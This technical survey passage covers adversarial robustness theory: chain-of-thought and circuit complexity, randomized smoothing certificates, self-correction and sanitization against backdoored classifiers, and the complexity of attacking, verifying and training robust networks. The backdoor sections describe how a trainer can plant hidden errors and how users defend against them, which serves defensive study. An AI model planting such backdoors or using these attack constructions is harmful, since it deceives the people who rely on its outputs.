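If a task's robust rule lies in P but outside TC0, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can apply it to inputs of every length without writing intermediate steps, but one that writes enough steps can. Combining A5 with the tasks of Degwekar and colleagues, in which an attacker overwrites an unencrypted copy of the label, gives an example.

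Suppose each input is a hint followed by n random permutations from A5, and the label is the composition of those permutations. The hint equals the label on unaltered inputs, and the attacker can change only the hint. A model that answers at once can copy the hint and make no errors on unaltered inputs. But if the attacker replaces every hint with the same permutation, the model has to work from the n permutations alone. He et al. point out that no shallow circuit does noticeably better than guessing on A5 when n is large, assuming that TC0 and NC1 differ. If they were equal, a shallow circuit would solve the task exactly. The robust error of a model that answers at once is therefore about 59/60 under this assumption. A model of fixed size that ignores the hint and writes n intermediate results has a robust error of zero.

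Some rules of this kind exist whether or not the conjecture is true. Merrill and Sabharwal's time bound implies that a Turing machine needs only about n² steps, ignoring logarithmic factors, to simulate a fixed transformer that answers at once. The time hierarchy theorem then implies that such a transformer cannot solve some problems that a Turing machine can solve in n³ steps, though a transformer that first writes a chain of about n³ tokens can. However, these problems are artificial, and the theorem guarantees only that the first transformer fails on some inputs, which may be rare.

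The conjecture is also about inputs of unlimited length. Merrill and Sabharwal prove in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* that a transformer with d layers can simulate any given finite automaton on inputs of up to about 2^((d−9)/4) tokens. That is about 54 tokens for 32 layers and 220,000 for 80. A large model could therefore, in principle, compose five-object permutations in a single forward pass for prompts of almost any practical length, so the theorem alone does not show that such a model needs a chain.

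Training also doesn't always find what a model can express. Parity lies in TC0, and some models of transformers can express it, yet Amiri and colleagues recount that trained transformers fail to learn it on long inputs unless they write a chain. In their own experiments with up to 500 bits, models succeeded when the chain kept at least about every third intermediate result. A chain of thought may therefore help a model learn a robust rule even when the rule is in TC0. But even if weights exist that solve a problem in P, training may not find them, especially if nobody can supply correct chains to learn from.

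### When the altered input misleads the steps

In the hint example, the attacker cannot change the permutations. If the attacker could change one, every later row in the chain would be wrong, because applying the same permutation to two different rows always leaves them different. Writing more steps would not correct the error, since the model would be computing each step correctly from false data.

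The model also cannot make up for a damaged chain when it gives its final answer. He and colleagues proved that once the chain is finished, a model is no more accurate than the best shallow circuit that reads the input and the chain. On a task like A5, where the input alone is useless to a shallow circuit, the information left in the chain limits how accurate the answer can be.

Other computations can dampen a disturbance. *Bounds of Chain-of-Thought Robustness* (2025) analyses how much the input can change while the change in the output stays within a set limit. The tolerated change grows with the number of reasoning steps, but even infinitely many steps do not eliminate the effect of the change. For a simplified transformer with linear attention, the tolerated change shrinks as the norms of the vectors representing the input and the model's internal state increase.

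Both findings can hold at once. Suppose each step halves the existing error but also rereads the altered input, which adds an error of 0.1. An initial error of 1 then falls to 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3, and approaches 0.2 without going below it. Whether the steps of a real chain behave like this or like the permutations depends on the task, and on whether the attacker has blurred the relevant facts or replaced them.

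### Depth in the law of robustness

The law of robustness is also relevant to whether steps can replace parameters. In Bubeck and Sellke's theorem, the minimum Lipschitz constant for a network with D layers is of order √(nd/(Dp)). A weight that appears in several places counts only once in p, so repeating a layer increases D without increasing p. The earlier example had a million parameters and a million examples in 100 dimensions, which gave a minimum of 10 without the factor D. Repeating one layer 100 times would lower it to 1.

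This probably overstates the benefit of depth, because the factor D allows for the worst case, in which the effect of a small change to a weight multiplies from layer to layer. Bubeck and Sellke also proved a bound of order √(nd/(p log B)), up to logarithmic factors. Here B is the product, over all layers, of the largest factor by which each layer's weights can stretch a vector, with factors below 1 counted as 1. If B is at most polynomial in n and d, log B adds only another logarithmic factor, and the bound barely depends on D. Repeating a layer 100 times gives B = 1 if the layer never stretches a vector. If the layer can double the length of some vectors but stretches none further, B = 2¹⁰⁰ and log B ≈ 69, so the bound allows repetition to improve robustness.

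But B is also an upper bound on the network's own Lipschitz constant. Depth could replace many parameters only in a network whose layers have stretching factors that multiply to an astronomical number but almost cancel when the layers act together. Bubeck and Sellke knew of no such network and left the role of depth open. Their calculation covers only layers of weighted sums followed by fixed nonlinear functions. Attention multiplies computed values by one another, so transformers would need a separate estimate.

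### Trading parameters for operations

Bounds on the VC dimension allow a more general exchange between parameters and computation. In 1995 Goldberg and Jerrum proved that if a program uses p real-valued parameters and labels each input with at most t arithmetic operations and comparisons, then the class of functions it computes as the parameters vary has VC dimension at most of order pt.

Each comparison in such a program tests the sign of an expression in the parameters. A program with t operations has at most about 2ᵗ paths, and the expressions are equivalent to polynomials of degree at most about 2ᵗ. For m inputs there are about m·2ᵗ polynomials in p variables, and a classical theorem limits their sign patterns to roughly (m·4ᵗ/p)ᵖ, ignoring constants. Labelling the m inputs in every possible way requires 2ᵐ patterns, so m is at most of order pt. An ordinary network uses each parameter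 about once per input, so t is about p, which gives the p² limit that applied to memorization.

Kim and colleagues recall that a class able to robustly memorize any N points in d dimensions must have a VC dimension of order Nd when the protected balls nearly touch. Combining the two theorems gives an inference that neither states on its own:

p · t must be at least of order N · d.

For 10,000 points in 100 dimensions, ignoring constants, this bound allows 1,000 parameters with 1,000 operations per input, or 100 parameters with 10,000 operations, but it does not show that either program exists. For ordinary memorization, extra computation can replace parameters. The bit-packing networks use about √N parameters and √N operations, so pt is close to N.

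The factor d appears only when the robustness ratio ρ is at least about √(1 − 1/d), which is 0.995 for d = 100. At smaller ratios, the same reasoning requires pt to be of order N/(1 − ρ²). For ρ = 0.5 that is 1.33N, hardly more than ordinary memorization requires. The inference is therefore consistent with operations replacing parameters, but at moderate ratios it gives almost no information about how much more of either robustness requires.

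It also does not cover a language model that samples its text, because the model draws each token at random and the VC dimension requires the answer to be a fixed function of the input and parameters. Fixing the random draws in advance would make it one, but a guarantee for one set of draws would not carry over to another. The model also computes exponentials to turn scores into probabilities, and the known VC bounds are weaker for programs that compute exponentials. The law of robustness does not cover the model's text either, even if the model always writes the most probable token. The text then jumps from one token to another, as a classifier's labels do, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant.

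## Methods that provably gain robustness from computation at test time

The argument that a longer chain of thought improves robustness depends on a conjecture about TC0 and on training finding the right steps. Other ways of using computation on an input are proven to improve robustness. Most of them run the trained model many times without changing it, either on noisy copies of the input or on quite different inputs.

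### Voting over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing turns any classifier f, the base classifier, into a smoothed classifier g. For an input x, g answers with the class that f is most likely to assign to x plus Gaussian noise, which has standard deviation σ in every coordinate. Let p₁ be the probability that f assigns the winning class to a noisy copy, and p₂ the probability for the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that g gives the same answer at every point within a Euclidean distance of

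R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard Gaussian variable stays below with probability p. With two classes this is σΦ⁻¹(p₁). If f labels 90% of the noisy copies "cat", for example, the answer "cat" holds out to 1.28σ.

The proof for two classes uses the base classifier that would lose the most votes when the input and its cloud of noisy copies move together. This classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to the movement, with all the copies assigned to the other class on the far side. The boundary lies Φ⁻¹(p₁) standard deviations from the centre of the cloud, so after a move of length t the winning class still has a share Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − t/σ) of the votes. This share stays above one half until t reaches σΦ⁻¹(p₁). Because the base classifier could have this boundary, the vote shares alone cannot guarantee a larger radius.

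The theorem holds for any f, however steep or irregular, but smoothing does not help every classifier. If f is linear, g gives the same answers as f everywhere, so smoothing would leave the plain sum in Nakkiran's coin-flip task as fragile as before.

The law of robustness also applies if g averages a network's scores over the noise instead of counting labels. The average depends on the same p parameters, and a small change to them changes the average by at most as much as it changes the scores. Averaging can therefore make a small network smoother only if the result no longer fits the noise in the training labels.

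### What more copies can and cannot improve

Nobody can compute the vote shares of a large network exactly, so a program runs f on N random copies. It then calculates a lower bound on p₁ that has at most a 0.1% chance of being too high, and puts that bound into the formula for the certified radius. If f assigns all N copies to the same class, the bound is 0.001^(1/N), because with any smaller p₁ the chance of this would be below 0.1%. The table gives the resulting radius for two classes.

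| Copies | Radius if all copies agree | Radius if 90% agree |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50σ | 0.76σ |
| 1,000 | 2.46σ | 1.11σ |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ | 1.23σ |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ | 1.26σ |
| no limit | no limit | 1.28σ |

Even with unanimous votes, a thousand times as many copies extends the radius only from 1.5σ to 3.8σ. With 90% agreement there is little left to gain after the first few thousand. Seferis, Kollias and Cheng (2024), in *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency*, found that using 10 to 100 times fewer copies commonly shortens the radius by only about 20%. Their approximate formula for the radius,

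σΦ⁻¹(p₁ − z√(p₁(1 − p₁)/N)), with z ≈ 3.1 at 99.9% confidence,

also indicates when further sampling is no longer worthwhile.

Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet photograph using 100,000 copies of it, and 0.15 seconds to label a photograph without a certificate using 100 copies.

A larger vote also makes the answer itself more reliable under attack. Suppose that f is right on 90% of the noisy copies and an attacker moves the input by 1.2σ, just inside the radius of 1.28σ. In the worst case, f is then right on only 53% of the copies. A majority vote of 100 copies is wrong about one time in four, a vote of 1,000 about 2% of the time, and a vote of 10,000 practically never. More computation per input therefore increases robustness with the parameters fixed. The procedure that Cohen and colleagues recommend abstains when the vote is close, so an attacker can force it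 to abstain. On unaltered ImageNet photographs, it abstained 12% of the time with 100 copies and 1% with 10,000.

Using more copies does not raise p₁, which depends on the base classifier and the noise. Networks trained only on clean photographs often fail on noisy ones, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs with added noise. A larger σ lengthens the radius for a given p₁ but hides more of the picture. With σ = 0.25, their smoothed ImageNet classifier was right on 67% of photographs and certifiably right within a distance of 0.5 on 49%. With σ = 1, it was right on 44% and certifiably right within a distance of 3 on 12%. For scale, a distance of 1 is enough to change a thousand pixel values by 8 steps out of 255 each.

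One way to raise p₁ is to remove the noise before classifying. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) describes diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, as highly effective for this. The improvement then comes from a second trained network with its own parameters.

A network designed to have a small Lipschitz constant can certify its answer in one run, which avoids the repeated runs that smoothing needs. *LipNeXt* (2026) scales this approach to billion-parameter models. It argues that even a 0.1% rate of false certificates rules out smoothing for security-critical uses, and that reducing the rate would take many more noisy copies of the input. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) keeps smoothing but computes the effect of the noise from a locally linear approximation of the network, which makes certification nearly ten times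 faster.

### The limit for changes to every coordinate

Smoothing is much weaker against an attacker who may change every pixel slightly. Changing all d coordinates by ε moves the input a Euclidean distance of ε√d, so a certified radius of R covers changes of only R/√d per coordinate. A 224 × 224 colour photograph has d = 150,528 and √d ≈ 388, so covering changes of 4/255 per coordinate takes a Euclidean radius of 6.1. Even if 100,000 noisy copies all agreed, certifying that radius would require σ to be at least 1.6, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1.

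Other kinds of noise do not avoid the problem. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) considers noise drawn independently for each coordinate, and a base classifier that compares the sum of the coordinates with a threshold. The noise moves this sum by only about σ√d, whereas an attacker who can change each coordinate by ε can move it by εd. For fixed vote shares, an ε of order σ/√d is therefore enough to change the outcome.

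*Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) extended the limit to every noise distribution, including those with dependent coordinates. If the noise protects every base classifier against changes of up to ε per coordinate, its variance must grow at least in proportion to d in 99% of the coordinates. The variance must be this large because any allowed shift must leave the noise distribution nearly unchanged. Otherwise, some base classifier could detect the shift and vote differently.

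High resolution partly offsets this. Averaging each 4 × 4 block of a 224 × 224 photograph gives a 56 × 56 photograph and cuts the noise to a quarter, so σ can be four times as large for the larger photograph. Its √d is also four times as large, so the radius per pixel is the same at both resolutions.

The limits also apply only to guarantees that use the vote shares alone. According to *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023), a method called double sampling also measures f's vote shares under a second, truncated noise distribution. This lets it certify a Euclidean radius of order √d, which corresponds to a radius per coordinate that does not shrink as d grows.

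### Self-correction

Smoothing fails if f is wrong throughout the neighbourhood of x. Accidental errors may rarely be that extensive, but someone who trains a model for others could plant such errors around a chosen input with almost no effect on average accuracy. Hidden behaviour of this kind is called a backdoor. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) defend against backdoors with random self-reduction, a 1980s technique for correcting a program's answer on a particular input by using its answers on random inputs.

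Suppose each input x is a list of whole numbers modulo 101, and the true answer h(x) is a fixed weighted sum of them, also modulo 101. Since h is linear, h(x + r) − h(r) = h(x) for every list r. A model M approximates h but is wrong on 5% of all inputs. To find h(x), the user draws r uniformly at random and computes M(x + r) − M(r). Whatever x is, x + r is also uniformly random, so each query has a 5% chance of a wrong answer, and the difference is wrong at most 10% of the time. The user repeats this with fresh values of r and takes the most common result.

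| Rounds | Queries to the model | Chance of a wrong answer, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 10% |
| 5 | 10 | 0.9% |
| 11 | 22 | 0.03% |
| 21 | 42 | 1.4 in a million |
| 51 | 102 | 2 × 10⁻¹³ |

These bounds hold for every x, including inputs on which M is always wrong, because the method does not rely on M's answer at x. They hold even if an attacker chose x, as long as r is drawn afterwards. The guarantee is that the answer matches the true label of any input, so it involves no perturbation set or radius. The only condition on M is an average error below 25%, which ensures that a single round is right more than half the time.

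*Backdoors in ML* (Alam and Saalmann, 2026), a set of notes from an MIT lecture, explains the extension to polynomials. The user draws a random line through x. Along this line, a degree-k polynomial in many variables becomes a degree-k polynomial in one variable, so its values at k + 1 other points determine its value at x. Each of those points is uniformly random on its own, so with k = 3 and a 5% average error, all four answers are right at least 80% of the time. Each round takes only four queries, even though a cubic polynomial in 100 variables can have 176,851 coefficients.

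Real-valued inputs are harder because x + r may fall outside the bounded region over which M is accurate on average, or in a part of it where M is wrong. Goldwasser and colleagues draw two random points on a line through x so that each point on its own is uniformly distributed over the region. They extrapolate linearly from M's answers at the two points to estimate the answer at x, repeat this, and take the median estimate. The number of queries does not depend on the dimension n, but the error grows by a factor of order n. For an answer within δ of the truth on every input, M must be within δ/(20n) on most inputs, which is δ/20,000 when n = 1,000. The error grows because nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional ball centred at x lies near its surface. The two points are therefore usually close together and far from x, so extrapolating to x greatly magnifies small errors in M's answers.

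These methods require the true function to have structure. The label of a cat photograph, for example, cannot be worked out from the labels of a random image and of the sum of the two images. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that a user can check M's average accuracy with a few labelled examples but generally has to assume the structure. A linear function is also easy to learn from scratch, though this takes on the order of n labelled examples and self-correction needs none. Alam and Saalmann list as an open question whether natural language is randomly self-reducible in any meaningful way.

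### Repairing a supplied classifier

*Testable Sanitization via Boundary Geometry* (Zampetakis, Mamali and colleagues, 2026) considers a bank that buys a classifier for loan applications and wants to know whether it is safe. The seller claims that the classifier has a small boundary volume, meaning that few applicants are within a distance r of a different decision. Random testing can easily miss the exceptions, because an attacker can use tiny, isolated regions of wrong labels that random inputs almost never hit.

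As Lange and colleagues describe the model, a testable sanitizer receives samples of the data and may query the classifier anywhere. It must either reject the classifier or return a repaired one that is close to the original and has a small boundary volume. It must not reject a classifier if the seller's claim about it is true. The repaired classifier can query the original whenever it labels an input. The method works for every data distribution, but the repaired classifier is robust only at a radius smaller than r by a factor of √d. Zampetakis and colleagues also show that, without assumptions about the distribution, this loss is unavoidable up to logarithmic factors.

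Randomized smoothing has the same factor of √d, and a simple case suggests why. Suppose a classifier is constant within a distance r of x, but its output may vary arbitrarily farther away. The noise has a typical length of σ√d, so the noisy copies stay within that distance only if σ is below about r/√d. A unanimous vote of 100,000 copies then certifies a radius of at most about 3.8r/√d, which is about 0.04r for d = 10,000.

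Lange and colleagues can avoid the loss for Gaussian data. They use the supplied classifier to label fresh random inputs, then train a replacement on them with their own robust learning algorithm. This moves the computation from test time to training, and the training is impractically slow. The method also doesn't guarantee that the replacement is right on every input that triggers a backdoor.

### Learning after the test inputs arrive

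A transductive learner sees the test inputs, without their labels, and uses them to choose its classifier, whereas an ordinary learner must choose before the attacker acts. In *Beyond Perturbations* (2020), Goldwasser, Kalai, Kalai and Montasser let the attacker submit any inputs, however unlike the training data. No classifier can be right on all such inputs, so theirs may abstain.

Suppose there are n training examples and n test inputs, and the true classifier belongs to a class of VC dimension V. The algorithm fits a classifier h from the class to the training examples, then searches the class for a rival that agrees with h on all the training examples but disagrees with it on at least a share λ of the test inputs. It abstains wherever h and the rival disagree, and repeats the search on the remaining test inputs until it finds no more rivals. The true classifier also agrees with h on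 the training examples, so if h were still wrong on a share λ of the test inputs, the true classifier would be a rival and the search would not have stopped.

Abstentions on ordinary inputs are rare for a similar reason. Each rival agrees with h on n ordinary examples, so it disagrees with h on only about V/n of all ordinary inputs, ignoring logarithmic factors. There are at most 1/λ rivals, so the abstention rate is at most about V/(λn). Setting λ = √(V/n) makes the two rates equal. With V = 10 and n = 100,000, both are about 1%.

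*Transductive Robust Learning Guarantees* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2021) presents a learner that never abstains, for attackers who may move each input by at most ε. The learner picks a classifier that is right on the training examples and constant within ε of every test input it receives. The original of each test input lies within that distance, so it gets the same label as the altered version. The classifier therefore errs on an altered input only if it would also err on the original, which happens for about a fraction V/n of the inputs. Such a classifier is guaranteed to exist if some member of the class is perfectly robust at radius 2ε.

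### Assumptions, costs and guarantees

| Method | What it assumes | What it spends | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized smoothing | Nothing for the certificate; for a useful one, a model that is usually right under noise | Hundreds to 100,000 runs per input | A stable answer within a Euclidean radius, with high confidence |
| Self-correction | A linear or polynomial true function, a known input distribution and a low average error | Tens of runs per input | An almost certainly correct answer on every input, or an approximate one for real numbers |
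| Testable sanitization | Nothing about the data; may reject if the seller's claim is false | Queries to the supplied classifier | Few inputs near the boundary, at a radius smaller by √d |
| Transductive learning with abstention | A true classifier in a class of finite VC dimension | New training for each batch of inputs | Few errors on any inputs and few abstentions on ordinary ones |
| Transductive learning without abstention | A classifier in the class that is robust at twice the radius | New training for each batch of inputs | Few errors on inputs altered within the radius |

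Only self-correction guarantees the right answer on an input the attacker chooses freely, but it also requires the strongest assumptions about the task.

In smoothing and self-correction, no run depends on the result of another. If the base model is a shallow circuit, the whole procedure is also a shallow circuit once the random draws are fixed, because threshold gates can count the votes. The proofs therefore support running a model many times in parallel, but they do not show that a long sequence of reasoning steps has the same effect. A network containing N copies of the base model could compute the same vote in a single pass. Running one copy N times is therefore equivalent to running a network N times as large, although all the extra weights would be duplicates.

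## Whether attacker or defender faces the harder computation

The definition of robust error allows for an attacker with unlimited skill, but real attackers have limited time, and so do the people who train and check models. Complexity theory compares their tasks by the quantifiers each one contains:

- **Attacking** f at x: there exists a z in U(x) with f(z) ≠ f(x).
- **Verifying** that f is robust at x: for all z in U(x), f(z) = f(x).
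- **Robust training**: there exist parameters θ such that, for all z in U(x), the network with those parameters gives z and x the same label.

### Attack, verification and training

A yes-or-no problem is in NP if every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, and in coNP if every "no" does. Attacking a classifier is in NP because an altered input that changes the label is such a proof, and running the classifier on it is the check. Verifying that the classifier is robust is in coNP because the same altered input proves that it isn't.

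Robust training belongs one level above NP, in the class Σ₂ᴾ, because even checking proposed parameters means ruling out every attack. An NP-style search could solve any problem in Σ₂ᴾ if it got instant answers to all NP problems. Theorists generally assume that Σ₂ᴾ is strictly larger than NP, as *Geometric and computational hardness of bilevel programming* (2024) explains.

Katz et al. proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that verifying even simple properties of a ReLU network is NP-complete. Marro and Lombardi proved in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (2023) that attacking a ReLU classifier is also NP-complete, verifying its robustness at a point is coNP-complete, and robust training is Σ₂ᴾ-complete, even for a single input.

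These proofs rely on the ability of ReLU networks to compute logical formulas. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) builds such a network from a formula with m clauses, each of which requires at least one of three conditions such as "variable 5 is false". Deciding whether some assignment satisfies all the clauses is NP-complete. The network has one input between 0 and 1 for each variable and four ReLU neurons for each clause. Its output is higher when the inputs are close to 0 or 1 and when more clauses are satisfied. The largest possible output is (m − u)/3, where u is the smallest number of clauses that an assignment can leave unsatisfied.

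A classifier can then choose its label by whether this output exceeds (m − ½)/3. When every input is ½, the output is −m/6, which is below the threshold. An attacker who may shift each input by ½ can change the label only if the formula is satisfiable, so a fast attack that worked on every network would give a fast way to solve every problem in NP.

For robust training, Marro and Lombardi turn some of the formula's variables into parameters and leave the rest as inputs. The trainer must then choose the parameters so that no choice of inputs changes the label. The problem must also specify which parameter settings are valid, because otherwise the trainer could set every weight to zero and get a constant classifier, which would be perfectly robust.

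Simplifying the network makes verification easier only in extreme cases. If every neuron is linear, the problem reduces to linear programming, which computers solve quickly (*Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)*, 2026). For deep ReLU networks whose input is a single real number, *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports that verification takes polynomial time with one neuron per layer but is NP-complete with four. The complexity for widths of two and three remains open. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, proved that computing a network's Lipschitz constant instead is also NP-hard, and that even approximating it is NP-hard for networks with three or more layers.

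### Why worst-case hardness need not stop an attacker

NP-completeness means only that some networks are hard to attack, and the proofs use networks that encode difficult formulas. The Reluplex solver proved several properties of aircraft networks with 300 ReLU neurons each, although 300 neurons can be "on" or "off" in about 10⁹⁰ combinations.

An attacker also doesn't need an exact solution. Marro and Lombardi ran seven quick attack methods on about 2,300 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, then used an exact solver to find the nearest input with a different label. The best quick attack overestimated the distance by an average of only 4% on MNIST and 2% on CIFAR-10. The networks were small, with 2,000 to 80,000 parameters, and the averages leave out the 12% to 16% of cases, possibly the hardest, in which the solver did not find the exact distance.

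Soltanalian proved that if an exact verifier were fast on average for every network after random noise with a standard deviation of 1/2,048 was added to each weight, fast randomized algorithms could solve all of NP. This suggests that networks can be hard to verify even when their weights are not finely balanced. The proof uses formulas that are either satisfiable or leave at least a tenth of their clauses unsatisfied under every assignment. The largest outputs in the two cases lie at least 0.017m above or below a threshold, while the noise typically moves the output by at most about 0.009m. Soltanalian does not claim that typical trained networks are hard to verify.

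Marro and Lombardi suggest that the gap between NP and Σ₂ᴾ helps explain why attackers keep breaking new defences. They note that formulas of the form "there exists … for all" are much harder to solve in practice than ordinary ones. But both attacking and robust training are intractable in the worst case, and attackers succeed because the networks they face are far from the worst case. The theorem doesn't show that robust training is still hard for those networks.

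### A defence that attacks its own inputs

The Σ₂ᴾ result applies to a defender who must fix the parameters before the attacker moves. Marro and Lombardi also propose a test-time defence, Counter-Attack, which searches within ε of each input for a point that gets a different label. If it finds one, it flags the input for rejection or for review by a slower system. Otherwise it returns the classifier's label.

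Suppose an attacker moves x by at most ε to a point z with a different label. Then x is also within ε of z, so an exact search of the points within ε of z will find x, or another point whose label differs from z's, and flag z. This check therefore catches every attack of size at most ε.

An attacker who may move x farther than ε must find a mislabelled point z such that all points within ε of z share its label. Marro and Lombardi proved that this "there exists … for all" problem is Σ₂ᴾ-complete. Running the defence is only NP-hard, so the attacker now has the harder problem. However, Marro and Lombardi expect attacks to be easy in practice if the attacker may move x much farther than ε.

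Counter-Attack also flags unaltered inputs that lie within ε of a boundary, so it needs a fairly robust classifier. Exact searches are slow, too. Marro and Lombardi's experiment took about 45,000 core-hours for some 41,000 image-network pairs, or roughly one core-hour each. A quick attack method could replace the exact search, but it might miss a nearby point across the boundary and let a wrong label through.

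### Errors that are easy to find

For some distributions, an attacker with limited time provably succeeds. Suppose inputs are strings of 10,000 fair coin flips, and a classifier errs only on the 1% of strings with the most ones (more than about 5,116). Since 99% of strings have at least 4,884 ones, changing at most 233 zeros to ones turns any of these into an error. More generally, when n coordinates are independent, almost every input is within about √n coordinate changes of any set with a constant share of the probability, including a classifier's errors. This is an instance of concentration of measure, the phenomenon behind isoperimetry.

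That argument shows only that a nearby error exists. *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?* (Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) proved that an attacker can find such an error in polynomial time. The attacker goes through the coordinates in order and samples random completions to estimate how each possible value would affect the chance of ending in an error. If some value raises the chance by at least about 1/√n, the attacker uses it. Otherwise, the attacker keeps the original value unless it lowers the chance, in which case the attacker substitutes one that does not. The chance never falls, so only about √n large increases can occur. Bounding the number of other substitutions requires a longer argument.

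To raise an error rate of μ to ρ, the attacker changes on average at most

(2/μ) · √(n · ln(2/(1 − ρ)))

coordinates. With a million coordinates, raising the error from 10% to 99% takes at most about 46,000 changes, under 5% of the input. For the coin-flip example, with μ = 1% and n = 10,000, the formula also gives about 46,000, which is more than the number of coordinates and therefore says nothing. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) extends the polynomial-time attack to initial error rates as low as 1 divided by any polynomial in n.

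The theorem does not cover photographs, because their pixels are not independent. It also assumes that the attacker can change each chosen coordinate by any amount and look up true labels. An attack succeeds if the prediction is wrong for the altered input, whose true label may differ from that of the original.

### Errors that exist but are infeasible to find

In *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019) used digital signatures to construct tasks where computational limits protect the defender. Whoever holds a secret key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but forging one without the secret key is computationally infeasible.

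Garg and colleagues start from any task with an accurate but fragile classifier. They generate a new pair of keys for each input x, then attach a short signature of x and the public key needed to check it. The new classifier first checks the signature. It reports tampering if the check fails and otherwise labels x as before.

An attacker who changes x must also supply a valid signature for the new version. Forging one is infeasible in polynomial time, so the attacker would have to substitute a public key whose secret key they know. The input stores the public key in an error-correcting code, so replacing it means changing a constant fraction of the input's bits. A polynomial-time attacker who can change fewer bits than that can hardly raise the error above its ordinary level. An attacker with unlimited time can alter a few bits of x and try every possible signature until one is valid. The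 altered input is still close to the original because signatures are short.

This theorem doesn't contradict Mahloujifar and Mahmoody's, because a signature depends on the rest of the input, so the coordinates are not independent. But the underlying classifier is as fragile as before, and the protection comes from a source that signs its data. Garg and colleagues also built a task whose classifier must always give a label. Each input repeats the signature so many times that the attacker can't change every copy. Attackers with unlimited computation can raise the error to about one half, while polynomial-time attackers leave it near zero.

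A converse also holds. If a task's data can be generated efficiently, and a classifier for it withstands attackers with limited computation better than attackers with unlimited computation, then some NP problems are hard on average. Such protection therefore depends on an unproven assumption about computation.

### A game with limits on both sides

Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, analysed a contest in which both sides have limited computation. The attacker may submit any inputs, not only small alterations, but they must look natural, because the defender can flag suspicious ones. For every classification task that circuits of size S can learn, at least one of three things exists:

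- a *defence*, which is an accurate classifier that either answers the attacker's inputs mostly correctly or flags them;
- a *transferable attack*, which produces natural-looking inputs that fool every defender within the size limit;
- a *watermark*, which is a classifier with secret, natural-looking test questions. Anyone who copies the classifier and has too little computation to retrain it gets them wrong, which lets the owner prove that it is a copy.

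| What exists | Size of the party that has it | Opponents it beats |
|---|---|---|
| Defence | order S | smaller than about √S / log S |
| Transferable attack | S | up to size S |
| Watermark | S | smaller than about √S / log S |

As a rule of thumb, a defender who faces an attacker with computation T needs about T², if a defence exists at all.

Gluch and colleagues removed the watermark from the list in their paper with Goldwasser, which also covers computing after the attacker has moved. They showed that every learnable classification task has either a defence of size about S against attackers smaller than √S, or a transferable attack of size about S against defenders smaller than √S.

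The squared size comes from the number of possible opponents. A circuit of size s takes about s log s bits to describe, so each side has about 2^(s log s) options. By the minimax theorem, either some random mixture of attackers does well against every defender of size s, or some random mixture of defenders does well against every attacker of size s. A nearly optimal mixture needs about as many circuits as the logarithm of the number of options, which is s log s. Each circuit has size s, so the whole mixture has size s², up to logarithmic factors.

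The guarantees are weak. For one choice of constants, a transferable attack makes every small defender err on at least 10% of its inputs. The alternative is a defence that either errs on less than 25% of the attacker's inputs or flags them at a rate at least 0.005 percentage points different from the rate for natural inputs. Detecting a difference that small could take a hundred million inputs. The proof also shows only that a suitable mixture exists, and finding it might take far more than T² computation.

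Some tasks clearly favour one side. Głuch and colleagues proved that if the true classifier belongs to a class of bounded VC dimension, a defence of polynomial size works even against unlimited attackers. They also constructed a task in which the attacker needs less computation than the defender. The task is to decide which side of a line a point on a circle lies on, and half of the points are encrypted in a way that still allows computation on them. The attacker estimates the line from about 1/ε examples and encrypts a point close to it. A defender with on the order of 1/ε² computation still misplaces the line slightly and cannot tell that the encrypted point is close to it. With ε = 0.01, the defender misclassifies about 5% of the attacker's inputs, compared with as little as 0.1% of natural ones.

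### Order of moves, secrets and costs

Whoever moves first usually has the harder problem, because their move has to withstand every reply. In the generative task of Gluch and colleagues, every fixed model of limited size can be attacked, but no attack beats a defender who computes after seeing the input. Just below a quadratic gap, the task therefore has neither a defence nor a transferable attack. The same paper proves a version of this result for data, in which a defender trained on K examples needs only about √K fresh ones at test time.

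A defender does not automatically benefit from moving last. Gluch and colleagues recount that when Croce and co-authors tested existing test-time defences against attackers who took the defence into account, none improved on ordinary fixed models, though all required more computation at inference. A test-time procedure has to remain robust even when the attacker can run it. Counter-Attack with an exact search does so within ε, because distance is the same in both directions.

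A secret key can give either side an advantage. In Garg and colleagues' tasks, the attacker lacks the signing key, while in a task from Gluch and colleagues, the defender lacks a decryption key. Each natural input in the second task contains the label, a single bit, in both plain and encrypted form. If an attacker replaces the plain bit with a random one, any defender who can't break the encryption will be wrong about half the time and can't detect the change.

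The balance also depends on how fast the computation each side needs grows. Lengthening a key makes signing or encrypting somewhat slower, but is believed to make forging or decrypting without the key vastly slower, so whoever benefits from the secret can stay ahead with little extra computation. The general theorem for classification gives a much weaker guarantee. Its rate is quadratic, so if attackers get a thousand times more computation, a defender may need a million times more to withstand them. Only experiments can show what rate applies to language models.

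## Checking outputs: when it is easier than producing them, and when it is impossible

A defender can also check the model's answers before using them. If the check never passes a wrong answer, an attacker who fools the model can only cause a refusal. The extra computation for checking would then provide robustness without a larger model. Such a check exists only for some tasks.

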